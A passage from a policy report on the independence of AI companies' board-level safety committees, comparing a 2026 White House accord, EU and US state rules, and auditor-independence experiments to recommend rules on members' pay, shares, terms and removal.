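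A public promise can also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertised an independent safety committee and never formed one might face a deception claim. A company that filled its committee with the chief executive's friends would be at less risk, because the Accord does not define independence.

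The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. Trump announced it on October 4, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If Congress copied the fourth layer into a statute word for word, companies would need a committee, but courts or regulators would have to decide what made it independent.

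### What the signatories have done since

Government officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is less firm than these. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the Accord.

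The dates make the Accord easier to check because outsiders can see in February whether six committees have met. But a single meeting to review compliance would be far less than the continuing oversight described in September. As reported by CNA, the dates also come with no conditions on who the members are, what they earn or how they can lose their seats.

Nvidia's board created a committee on national security and export controls in November 2026. Directors Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri sit on it. The board formed it five days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and amid questions from Congress about the company's chips. Neither NDTV Profit's *Who Is Suzanne Nora Johnson?* (2026) nor The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026) connects the committee with the Accord, so its creation does not show that Nvidia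 has kept its promise on AI safety.

Nvidia's committee shows what a board can arrange quickly when it wants to. The committee will meet at least quarterly, sometimes without managers present. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams will report to it directly, and it will retain its own outside experts. An AI safety committee with the same arrangements would have good staff support and access to information, whatever its members' pay. Huang's departure also exposes a weakness of a moral commitment, because he signed for Nvidia and no longer runs it, though the company still took part in the December meeting.

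Anthropic has strengthened its trust rather than announcing a new committee. In October it added Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard. He joined Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. Bernanke and Stubbs have had distinguished careers and probably worry less than most people about keeping their seats. That helps their independence, but the benefit would disappear if the trustees chose different kinds of people next time.

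### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The European Commission can fine those that don't up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

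That chapter's eighth commitment covers responsibility for systemic risk. A company can satisfy it by assigning oversight to a committee of its board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another "suitable independent body", such as a council. Smaller companies can give the job to a single board member. Executives manage the risks, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the company's processes are adequate.

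Neither the Code nor the Accord defines an independent body. The Code's clearest rule on conflicts of interest bars the executive who supports and monitors risk management from also running research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. A company therefore cannot ask its head of product to supervise the product's safety, though the head of product and the risk executive may still report to the same chief executive.

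The Code is stronger than the Accord on resources. It requires companies to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A committee that has to rely on briefings from managers could cite this commitment when asking for its own engineers.

Under the Code, companies should also set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and give the staff who assess risks enough independence to judge them without bias. These provisions apply to staff rather than to members of the oversight body, and they do not prohibit shares or bonuses. A company could pay its safety testers largely in shares and argue that careful review of their work cancels out the bias. The Code forbids retaliation against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities, but it does not stop a board from replacing committee members who refuse to approve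 a release.

Under a separate commitment, a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This limits releases, and the Accord has no similar limit. But the company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the oversight committee thinks the risk is too high and the full board disagrees, the Code does not give the committee the power to overrule it.

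### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside parties and review the results before releasing a model. The framework must also describe the "internal governance practices" that put these processes into effect. SB 53 does not require a safety committee, so a company could comply by describing a group of executives who meet once a month.

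SB 53 can nevertheless strengthen a committee that a company sets up by choice. Developers must follow the framework they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though that is trivial next to the revenue from a major model. If a company's framework states that no model goes on sale without its safety committee's approval, directors who ignore a refusal break state law. They can avoid this by changing the framework first, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so directors would have to explain publicly why they removed the committee's veto.

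The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to update directors on these reports at least every quarter. This gives employees like those who saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack another way to reach the board, but a quarterly update could easily come too late.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That office is a public authority, and creating it does not determine how a company should choose, pay or protect its own committee.

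The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a ban would help a safety committee even if the law didn't mention committees, because members could tell the directors that a release was illegal as well as unwise. The directors could still approve the release, but they would expose the company to legal risk.

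In a law review article on the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose a more direct approach: amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. The committee's independence would still depend on the same details that the Accord leaves out.

### Rules for outside auditors

Lawmakers have given more thought to the independence of outside auditors and certifiers than to the independence of company committees. An auditor determines whether a company's controls work, and a committee decides how the company should respond to the findings. An independent auditor does not make the committee it reports to independent, because the committee's members could all still own shares in the company.

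The Accord does not settle even the auditors' independence. Its signatories have not agreed on what auditors should test, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor. Each company can choose its own, so auditors still face the pressure to please clients that Saurous described. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The gap she points to is real, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance services and could profit from stricter rules on who may do this work.

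Before certain high-risk AI systems go on sale in the EU, a certification body must check them, and the AI Act requires that body to be independent of the system's maker. EU product safety laws, which cover AI built into products such as lifts, also prohibit certification bodies from basing the pay of their top managers and assessors on the number of assessments or their results.

This AI Act rule is the simplest form of pay independence, and a company could copy it into a safety committee's charter almost unchanged. It would not remove every financial pressure. The manufacturer usually chooses the certification body and pays its fee, so a body that rejects too many products may lose customers and eventually have to cut staff. The rule also does not cover the general-purpose models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release, which come under a different part of the Act.

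Two California bills from 2025 would have given the state some control over who checks AI companies, without changing who sits on a company's own safety committee. SB 813, in its 2025 text, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, with the organisations' independence from the industry as one consideration. Developers with certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

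### The five tests applied to each instrument

The table shows what each instrument requires of a company's own oversight body. It does not cover Illinois' SB 315.

| Instrument | Oversight body required? | Appointment | Removal | Pay | Staff and information | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, but the promise is voluntary | "Independent" committee of directors, with no definition | No rule | No rule | Reports from internal teams and auditors | Must see that problems are fixed; no stated power over releases |
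| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for most companies that follow its standard route | Board committee or other "suitable independent body", with no definition | No rule for members; some protection for staff who report concerns | Incentives for risk staff only | Adequate staff, money, information and computing power | Company cannot proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable; no veto for the body |
| California's SB 53 | No | No rule | No rule for members; protection for employees who report dangers | No rule | Quarterly updates to directors on employees' reports | Company must follow its published framework, which it can change |
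| New York's RAISE Act | No | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule for a committee; incident reports go to the state | No rule |
| EU certification rules | No; they cover outside certifiers | No rule | No rule | No rule for committees; certifiers' pay cannot depend on results | No rule | No rule |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 texts) | No; they cover outside certifiers and auditors | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

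## Does pay tied to company results change overseers' judgement?

Under the White House Accord, safety committee members can own the company's shares, and experiments with auditors and company directors suggest that this is a problem. Auditors report more honestly when the company they check cannot reward them for good news, and people playing audit committee members judge the accounts most objectively when they have no stock. But these experiments deal with accounts and pollution, where errors are common and often measurable. A disaster caused by an AI model would be rare and perhaps unprecedented, so the results apply only partly.

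### Two ways that pay can bias an overseer

Suppose a member of a safety committee owns $4 million of the company's shares and expects the price to fall by 5% if the committee refuses to release a model. Refusing would cost her $200,000. She may believe the model is dangerous and vote to release it anyway to keep the money. The usual remedies for cheating, such as inspections, fines and the threat of dismissal, work against this kind of deliberate self-interest.

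A committee member's shares in the company could sway her towards voting for a release even if she never thinks about the money. If the test results are ambiguous, she may find the reassuring explanation more convincing and ask fewer questions about it. If asked afterwards whether her shares had affected her vote, she would sincerely say no. Fines do little to prevent this kind of bias, because she doesn't think she has done anything wrong.

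MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that financial auditors can be biased without being corrupt, because the companies whose accounts they check also hire, pay and sometimes fire them. The article compares them with judges, doctors and teachers, whose interests and prejudices can also bias their decisions. If the argument is right, it isn't enough for committee members to declare their shares, since a declaration doesn't change how they read the evidence.

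*Can Auditor Be Independent?* describes an experiment on this unconscious favouritism with 72 German auditors who had at least two years' experience. German companies have a supervisory board separate from the managers, so the researchers could realistically vary who the auditor's client was. Answering to the supervisory board helped reduce the risk that financial considerations would compromise the auditors' independence. Experience also helped them cope with psychological pressure. An overseer's judgement therefore seems to depend on who they answer to as well as what they earn.

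Overseers can favour managers even when their pay stays the same. Most public companies in the United States announce their annual earnings before the auditors finish their work. In an experiment with partners and senior managers from audit firms, Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder (2019), in *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion*, found that an early announcement made auditors less likely to recommend corrections. An AI company that announces a launch date before its safety committee has met puts its members in much the same position, whatever it pays them.

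### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when overseers stop depending on the companies they check comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring yearly outside audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a textile factory, the most common kind. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported, even though an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports. The rules also required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running.

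Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest to hire and pay auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

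1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the cost of a full audit and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
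4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

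Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues present this as a test of the claim that auditors with close ties to their clients cannot be impartial. A firm that files false readings for one factory and accurate ones for another in the same year evidently knows how to be accurate, so at least some of the bias in Gujarat was deliberate or easy to avoid. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve oversight by changing incentives, though a committee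 member weighing ambiguous evidence has more room for unconscious bias than an engineer reading a gauge.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average.) Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so the dirtiest factories risked the most from an accurate report. Similarly, an honest safety committee may change little if the company's directors can ignore its findings without consequences.

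### Was it the pay?

The Gujarat experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in pay, because the researchers introduced several changes together. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop factories from picking lenient ones. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

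Auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before accuracy affected their fees, so some combination of random assignment, flat fees and back-checks was working. When the accuracy payments began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at the factories these auditors checked rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This suggests that the payments themselves helped. However, the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors would get accuracy payments, so they had to assume that nothing else changed suddenly at the same time.

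The success of the accuracy payments weakens the case for paying overseers a fixed amount, but those payments could work because someone else could measure the same chimney again. If a committee stops the release of an AI model, nobody learns whether the model would have caused a disaster. If it approves the release and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe or the company may have been lucky. A company that offered its committee a bonus for correct decisions would need someone to judge which decisions were correct, and that person would then have influence over the committee.

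The Gujarat findings apply best to external evaluators. Like the pollution auditors, evaluators measure something specific, and the companies they test usually hire them. A second team can often repeat their tests on the same model. An AI regulator could copy most of the Gujarat system by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a central fund and having another firm repeat a fifth of their tests. For safety committees, the experiment supports the more general point that overseers respond to who chooses and pays them, but it does not show how much members should earn.

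After seeing the results, Gujarat's regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the research. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Audit committees with stock

An audit committee's job is much closer to a safety committee's. Its members rarely measure anything themselves, and they have to decide whom to believe when managers and outside experts disagree. Independence rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client, yet investors often prefer the committee members who hire and oversee the auditor to own shares. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, tested whether owning shares affects members' judgement.

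An experiment compared three kinds of pay for students playing audit committee members in a simulated market. The first had no link to shares. The second worked like stock that members could sell now, so it rose with the wealth of current shareholders. The third rose with the wealth of future shareholders.

Magilke and colleagues found that the members without stock-like pay were the most objective. Those whose pay was tied to current shareholders' interests preferred aggressive reporting, which makes a company look healthier than it is, while those whose pay was tied to future shareholders' interests preferred reports that were too conservative. This makes sense because current shareholders gain from a high price when they sell, and future shareholders gain from a low price when they buy.

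The third group's results matter because a common compromise is to pay directors in shares they cannot sell for several years. In the experiment, members whose rewards were tied to the future were still biased, but in the opposite direction. The public might not mind a safety committee that is slightly too cautious, but long-term shares would not necessarily make members cautious about AI. An investor who plans to hold an AI company's shares for ten years may want it to release models quickly to win customers before its competitors do.

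The experiment let researchers observe directly whether members preferred a biased report, which is harder to do in a real boardroom. But the members were students, who had no careers as directors to protect and faced no shareholder lawsuits over their decisions. Real directors may also have far more money at stake. These differences could make the bias weaker or stronger in practice, so the experiment is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

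Experienced directors do not always behave as the students did. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* describes an experiment, led by Jim Bierstaker of Villanova University, in which 56 members of real audit committees read about a dispute between a company's managers and its outside auditor. According to Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support*, the researchers told some members that they were paid only in cash, and the others that they received 20% of their pay in cash and 80% in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Some of these options vested within the year, and others were long-term. Members with long-term options were more likely to support the auditor.

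*Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012) is probably the best experimental evidence for giving overseers a stake in the company. It may be compatible with the result from the students, who were most objective without any stock, even though the two appear to conflict. An auditor who challenges managers usually wants more cautious figures, and long-term rewards pushed the students towards caution as well. Siding with the auditor is good judgement if the auditor is right, but a member who always prefers caution would also side with an auditor who was wrong.

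In *The Influence of Director Stock Ownership and Board Discussion Transparency*, Rose, Mazza and colleagues (2013) tested whether disclosing board discussions changes how owning shares affects directors' judgement. They gave 72 working directors a case in which managers wanted to count revenue aggressively to meet analysts' forecasts, against the advice of the company's own head of audit. Some directors had to imagine owning shares worth at least four times their yearly cash pay, and others had to imagine owning none. The researchers also varied whether shareholders and auditors would find out about the board's discussion.

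Publicity made the directors with shares more likely to oppose the managers, but not the directors without shares. Rose and colleagues had expected directors with shares to worry about looking selfish, and those without shares to worry that a public dispute would lower the share price and hurt investors. If this explanation is right, publicity is especially important for a committee whose members hold shares, and OpenAI's committee meets in confidence. The explanation would also mean that members without shares may still think like shareholders, especially if they are directors who owe the company a duty of loyalty.

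None of these experiments involved people who oversee AI, but researchers could adapt them fairly easily. They could give experienced directors a file on a fictional model, tell some of them that they owned shares in the company, and compare how many in each group approved the release. They could also hide a serious test result on page 212, as Larkfield's managers did, and see whether pay affected who found it.

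### Options and misreporting in real companies

Researchers have also compared pay with results at companies, where the money and consequences are real but pay is not randomly assigned. Lynch and Williams (2012), in *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?*, found more earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look the way managers want, at companies whose audit committee members had stock options.

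The options may have made the committee members more lenient, but there are other explanations. Young, fast-growing companies may pay in options because they are short of cash, and may also be under more pressure to report impressive profits. A chief executive who wants a compliant committee might choose friendly members and offer them generous options. In that case, replacing the options with cash would leave the friendly members in place.

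By contrast, Rose and colleagues cite several other studies of real companies that link directors' shareholdings to better company performance. One of them, by Bhagat and Tookes, separated the shares that outside directors chose to own from those their companies required them to own. Only the voluntary holdings were associated with better performance later. If owning shares made directors better overseers, the required holdings should have helped too. A simpler explanation is that directors buy more shares when they expect the company to do well.

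Good financial results are also a poor measure of safety, because a company can be very profitable for years while taking a risk that has not yet caused harm.

Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) is more relevant to disasters because it covers extreme losses at American banks. They scored banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

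This is also a correlation, and it may exist because cautious banks both lent carefully and gave their risk officers more authority. It is little evidence about pay independence, because the score counts high pay as a sign of an officer's standing and doesn't measure whether the pay rises with the bank's profits. Its most useful suggestion for AI companies is that overseers with a senior position may be more effective than overseers whom executives can ignore, and a safety committee could lack that standing even if its pay were fixed.

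### Don't shareholders lose from a disaster too?

There is a reasonable argument for having overseers own shares. A committee member on a flat fee earns the same for skimming a safety file as for reading all of it, and shares would give that member a reason to be attentive. *Equity-Based Compensation and the Effectiveness of Audit Committees* notes that shares could also help companies recruit talented directors. Long-term shareholders also have good reason to want to prevent a catastrophe caused by one of the company's models, because it might make their shares worthless.

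Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else can be far greater. Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion, and releasing a new model will raise its value by 5%, or $10 billion, if nothing goes wrong. The release also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs outsiders $5 trillion. A committee member with $2 million in shares has a 99% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing the full $2 million. On average, the release makes her $79,000 richer, even if she never plans to sell. The average cost to outsiders is $50 billion, five times the most the company could gain.

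Her shares would give her a financial reason to refuse the release only if the chance of disaster were above about 4.8%. If the $5 trillion of harm to outsiders is also counted, the release does more harm than good once the chance exceeds about 0.2%, though including the benefits to users would raise this second figure. Between the two figures, her financial interest favours a release that a neutral person would refuse. Making her hold the shares for longer doesn't close the gap, because she would still not bear the $5 trillion loss.

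Stock options make the problem worse. If the member's options let her buy shares at today's price, she makes money when the price rises and gets nothing when it falls, whether by 10% or 100%. She could profit from the release even if a disaster were quite likely. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they avoid this conflict.

Fixed pay could create a milder bias towards refusal. A member without shares gains nothing when a useful model reaches hospitals or laboratories, but may take much of the blame if it hurts someone. Refusing could therefore feel safer than approving, even when the model is worth releasing. The experiment by Magilke and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, since members without stock were the most objective and those with future stock-based pay were too cautious. But the participants were students who faced no risk of being blamed for a catastrophe.

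## Which rules on pay and tenure would protect a committee's judgement?

A safety committee member has least to lose from refusing a release if she owns no shares in the company, earns a fixed fee for a single term and cannot lose her seat over a decision. American rules for audit committees and international rules for banks' risk staff include only some of these protections. They are also meant mainly to protect investors and the financial system, while a safety committee has to protect anyone a model might harm.

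### Rules for audit committees

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several large companies collapsed amid accounting scandals. Section 301 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to set independence requirements for the audit committees of listed companies. The SEC did so in Rule 10A-3.

The current text of eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* bars audit committee members from accepting any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, apart from their pay as directors. The ban also covers fees to a member's spouse or young children, and to a law firm, consultancy or investment bank in which the member is a partner or executive. Members may not control the company or work as executives of a business that does.

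Some companies wanted the SEC to let audit committee members accept small fees for work outside their board duties. The SEC refused in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), because Congress had written "any" fee and a company can easily find another adviser if the sum is trivial. But the rule does not limit how much directors earn for serving on the board, or in what form, so a member can receive $3 million in shares as a director even though accepting $5,000 for a day's consulting would break the rule.

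The rule also doesn't cap shareholdings. A shareholder who is not an executive and owns no more than 10% of the voting shares automatically counts as not controlling the company. A 10% holding in a company worth $200 billion could be worth $20 billion. Someone who owns more can still qualify, depending on the circumstances.

This leniency makes some sense for audit committees, which the SEC wanted to serve shareholders. Members who own shares lose money alongside other shareholders when false accounts come to light. The argument is much weaker for a safety committee, because most of the people it protects own no shares in the company. The SEC is also stricter with outside auditors, and its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* covers investments that auditors and their families hold in the companies they audit. A safety committee's charter could combine the fee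 rule for audit committees with the share rule for auditors.

Rule 10A-3 also permits many business ties. Its fee ban covers professional advice, but not lending or most other commercial relationships, which the SEC left to the stock exchanges to regulate. The head of a company that sells chips to an AI company could satisfy the rule. Someone who stopped consulting for the AI company a week ago could also satisfy it, because the rule covers only current ties. A member may sit on the boards of two affiliated companies if both pay only ordinary directors' fees, so the overlap between OpenAI's two boards would not by itself breach the rule.

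The rule is more useful in its provisions on resources. An audit committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate. The committee must also set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously. If Larkfield's committee had held the same rights over safety, it could have hired an engineer to read page 212, regardless of what its members earned.

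If Anthropic lists its shares on an exchange, Rule 10A-3 will apply to its audit committee, though the company will have up to a year to make every member independent. The rule will not apply to a safety committee unless the company gives the audit committee responsibility for safety, as the White House Accord allows. Other board committees face looser rules. Deloitte's *Requirements Under Section 10C* shows that stock exchanges must consider the sources of pay for members of the committee that sets executives' pay, but need not ban outside fees.

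### Rules for banks' risk staff

Banks employ risk officers to check the risks that their traders and lenders take. If a risk officer's bonus depends on a trader's profits, the officer has a reason to overlook a dangerous trade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum (an international group of regulators, now called the Financial Stability Board) addressed this problem in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009).

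Under the third principle, a bank must pay risk staff in a way that is "independent of the business areas they oversee and commensurate with their key role". People in those business areas should have no influence over risk officers' pay. The regulators also warned that if a bank pays risk officers too little, it might attract weaker candidates and its traders might not take the officers seriously.

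Under a similar rule in European Union law, which the European Banking Authority explains in its guidelines, banks should pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function. A committee of the board, or the directors who supervise management, must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. This makes it harder for a chief executive to punish an awkward risk officer with a small bonus.

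These rules separate a risk officer's pay from the trading desk's performance, but not necessarily from the bank's. The Financial Stability Forum also wanted the total amount available for bonuses to depend on the firm's overall performance. The Financial Stability Board's *Compensation Practices* describes the aim as matching employees' incentives with the firm's long-term profitability.

That compromise is reasonable in a large bank, where one trading desk may contribute little to total profits. It would work badly at an AI company that earns most of its money from one family of models, because a bonus linked to the whole company's results would rise or fall with the release that the committee was judging. Safety committee members therefore need a stricter rule than bank risk staff, under which their pay does not depend on the company's results.

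### What a refusal can cost a member

Suppose a safety committee member earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million in the company's shares. She expects the share price to fall by 5% if the committee blocks a release, which would cost her $150,000.

Her term is also about to end, and another term would bring three more years of fees, or $900,000. If blocking the release makes the company 20 percentage points less likely to renew her appointment, her expected loss is $180,000. The two losses total $330,000, more than she earns in a year.

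| Arrangement | Loss on shares | Expected loss of fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 fee, $3 million in shares, renewable term | $150,000 | $180,000 | $330,000 |
| $300,000 fee, no shares, renewable term | $0 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| $600,000 fee, no shares, renewable term | $0 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Either fee, no shares, single term | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Flat pay without shares removes only the first loss. A company might double her fee to make up for the missing shares, but that would also double what she could lose if it didn't renew her appointment. She would then expect to lose $360,000 by refusing, $30,000 more than when she owned shares. With these numbers, any flat fee above $550,000 makes her expected loss larger than it was under the original arrangement.

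A single non-renewable term removes the second loss, however much she is paid. It also makes a generous fee much safer, because nobody can offer her another term in return for approval. The table applies only if the company cannot dismiss her before the term ends.

### Seven rules and the incentives they remove

Each of the following rules deals with a different way in which a member might gain or lose from a decision.

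| Rule | Incentive it removes | Incentive that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Approving a release to earn a bonus | Keeping the fee for another term |
| Ban on the company's shares and options | Approving a release to raise the share price | Profiting from shares in other companies |
| Ban on holdings in suppliers and rivals | Approving a release to increase a supplier's sales, or refusing one to help a rival | Helping a future employer |
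| Payment from a trust or an industry levy | Pleasing managers who could cut or delay the fee | Pleasing whoever controls appointments |
| Single fixed term | Pleasing whoever decides on renewal | Avoiding early dismissal |
| Removal only for cause | Avoiding a refusal for fear of dismissal | Seeking work after the term |
| Limits on later employment | Approving a release in the hope of a job at the company | Seeking work that the limits do not cover |

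### Can a company still recruit experts?

Flat pay could put off good candidates, since a researcher who can earn far more in industry may not want to give up shares for a $300,000 fee. The Financial Stability Forum's warning about underpaid risk officers also applies to committee members, because executives may ignore a committee whose members could not get a better job.

One answer is to pay members a high flat fee for a single term. If the work takes 60 days a year, an annual fee of $300,000 amounts to $5,000 a day. This would probably attract many professors and retired engineers, but fewer mid-career staff at AI companies.

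Recruitment would also be easier if several companies adopted the same rule. Banks told the Financial Stability Forum that a firm that changed its pay practices alone would eventually have to return to its competitors' practices to attract staff. The six companies that signed the White House Accord could reduce this pressure by agreeing not to give shares to safety committee members, though candidates could still earn shares by taking an ordinary job in the industry.

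Many experts own shares in an AI company because they used to work there. Selling is the simplest solution, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The company could buy them back before the member joins, at the price outside investors last paid. Managers should not negotiate this price, since they could use a generous offer to reward a friendly candidate. Members could keep a fixed pension for earlier work at the company if, as under Rule 10A-3, it does not depend on continued service.

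Other remedies are weaker than requiring members to sell their shares in the company. A member could put her shares in a blind trust run by an independent manager, but she would know that the trust held them until the manager sold them. She could also step aside whenever a decision affected her shares, but she would then miss every important vote. A leading expert who refuses to sell can still advise the committee without a vote.

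Overseers can have voting power without a financial stake. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the special shares that let Anthropic's trustees elect directors carry only a very small financial claim.

A ban that covers only the company's own shares would miss holdings in suppliers, such as the Cerebras shares that a member of OpenAI's committee reportedly owns. A member who owns shares in a rival could also be tempted to refuse a release, because blocking it might help the rival win customers. A charter should therefore ban shares in suppliers and rivals too, but allow broad investment funds. If a member has $2 million in a fund that invests 7% of its money in the company, a 5% fall in the company's share price costs her only $7,000.

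### Who should send the cheque?

A company can put pressure on members by delaying or cutting even a flat fee. It can give up this power by paying several years' fees into a trust in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board. The trust should also have a fixed amount to spend, because members still depend on the company's executives if those executives decide each year how much to put in.

Under an industry levy, every AI company would contribute to a fund that paid the members of all their safety committees. No company could punish its own committee by withholding money. But the companies might lobby together for lower fees, and if the levy were voluntary, a company could leave after its committee's refusal cost it a lot of money. A compulsory levy would need a law or a contract that companies could not easily end.

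The fund should also fix members' fees in advance and keep any surplus for staff or testing. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would grow as companies released more models, so if members shared out whatever the fund collected, they would again gain from approving releases.

State salaries would also take payment out of the company's hands, but they would make members depend on whoever controls the public budget.

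### Terms, dismissal and the next job

A single term needs to be long enough for members to learn the work and see the results of some decisions. Six years might be enough, with members joining in different years so that the committee always has some experience. The main drawback is that a company loses good members when their terms end and has to keep mediocre ones until then.

The risk of early dismissal can undo the benefit of a single term. Suppose the member has four years left at $300,000 a year, or $1.2 million in total. If a refusal raises her chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, her expected loss is $240,000, which is more than the $180,000 she stood to lose when her term was renewable.

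Protection from removal deals with this incentive if the charter lists the permitted reasons for removing a member. The list could sensibly include serious misconduct, long absence and hidden financial interests. It should leave out "loss of confidence", because directors could lose confidence in anyone who refused a release. Someone other than the directors, such as a judge or an outside arbitrator, should decide whether a reason applies.

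A company might instead promise to pay dismissed members for the rest of their terms. This would protect the members' income but not the committee's work. If a delay would cost $3 billion, having to pay $1.2 million would hardly deter a company from replacing the member who wanted it.

A single term also makes members think more about what they will do afterwards. Suppose a member hopes to join the company as an executive for three years at $1 million a year. If a refusal lowers her chance by 10 percentage points, it costs her an expected $300,000, as much as her fee for a year. A rule that bans other jobs only during members' terms would not help.

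A two-year ban on working for the company after she leaves the committee would make such an implicit bargain harder to keep, because the managers who wanted to reward her might have left by then. The ban should cover consulting too, since a company can easily describe a job as advice. Extending it to the company's main investors and suppliers would stop them from offering her a job as the reward instead.

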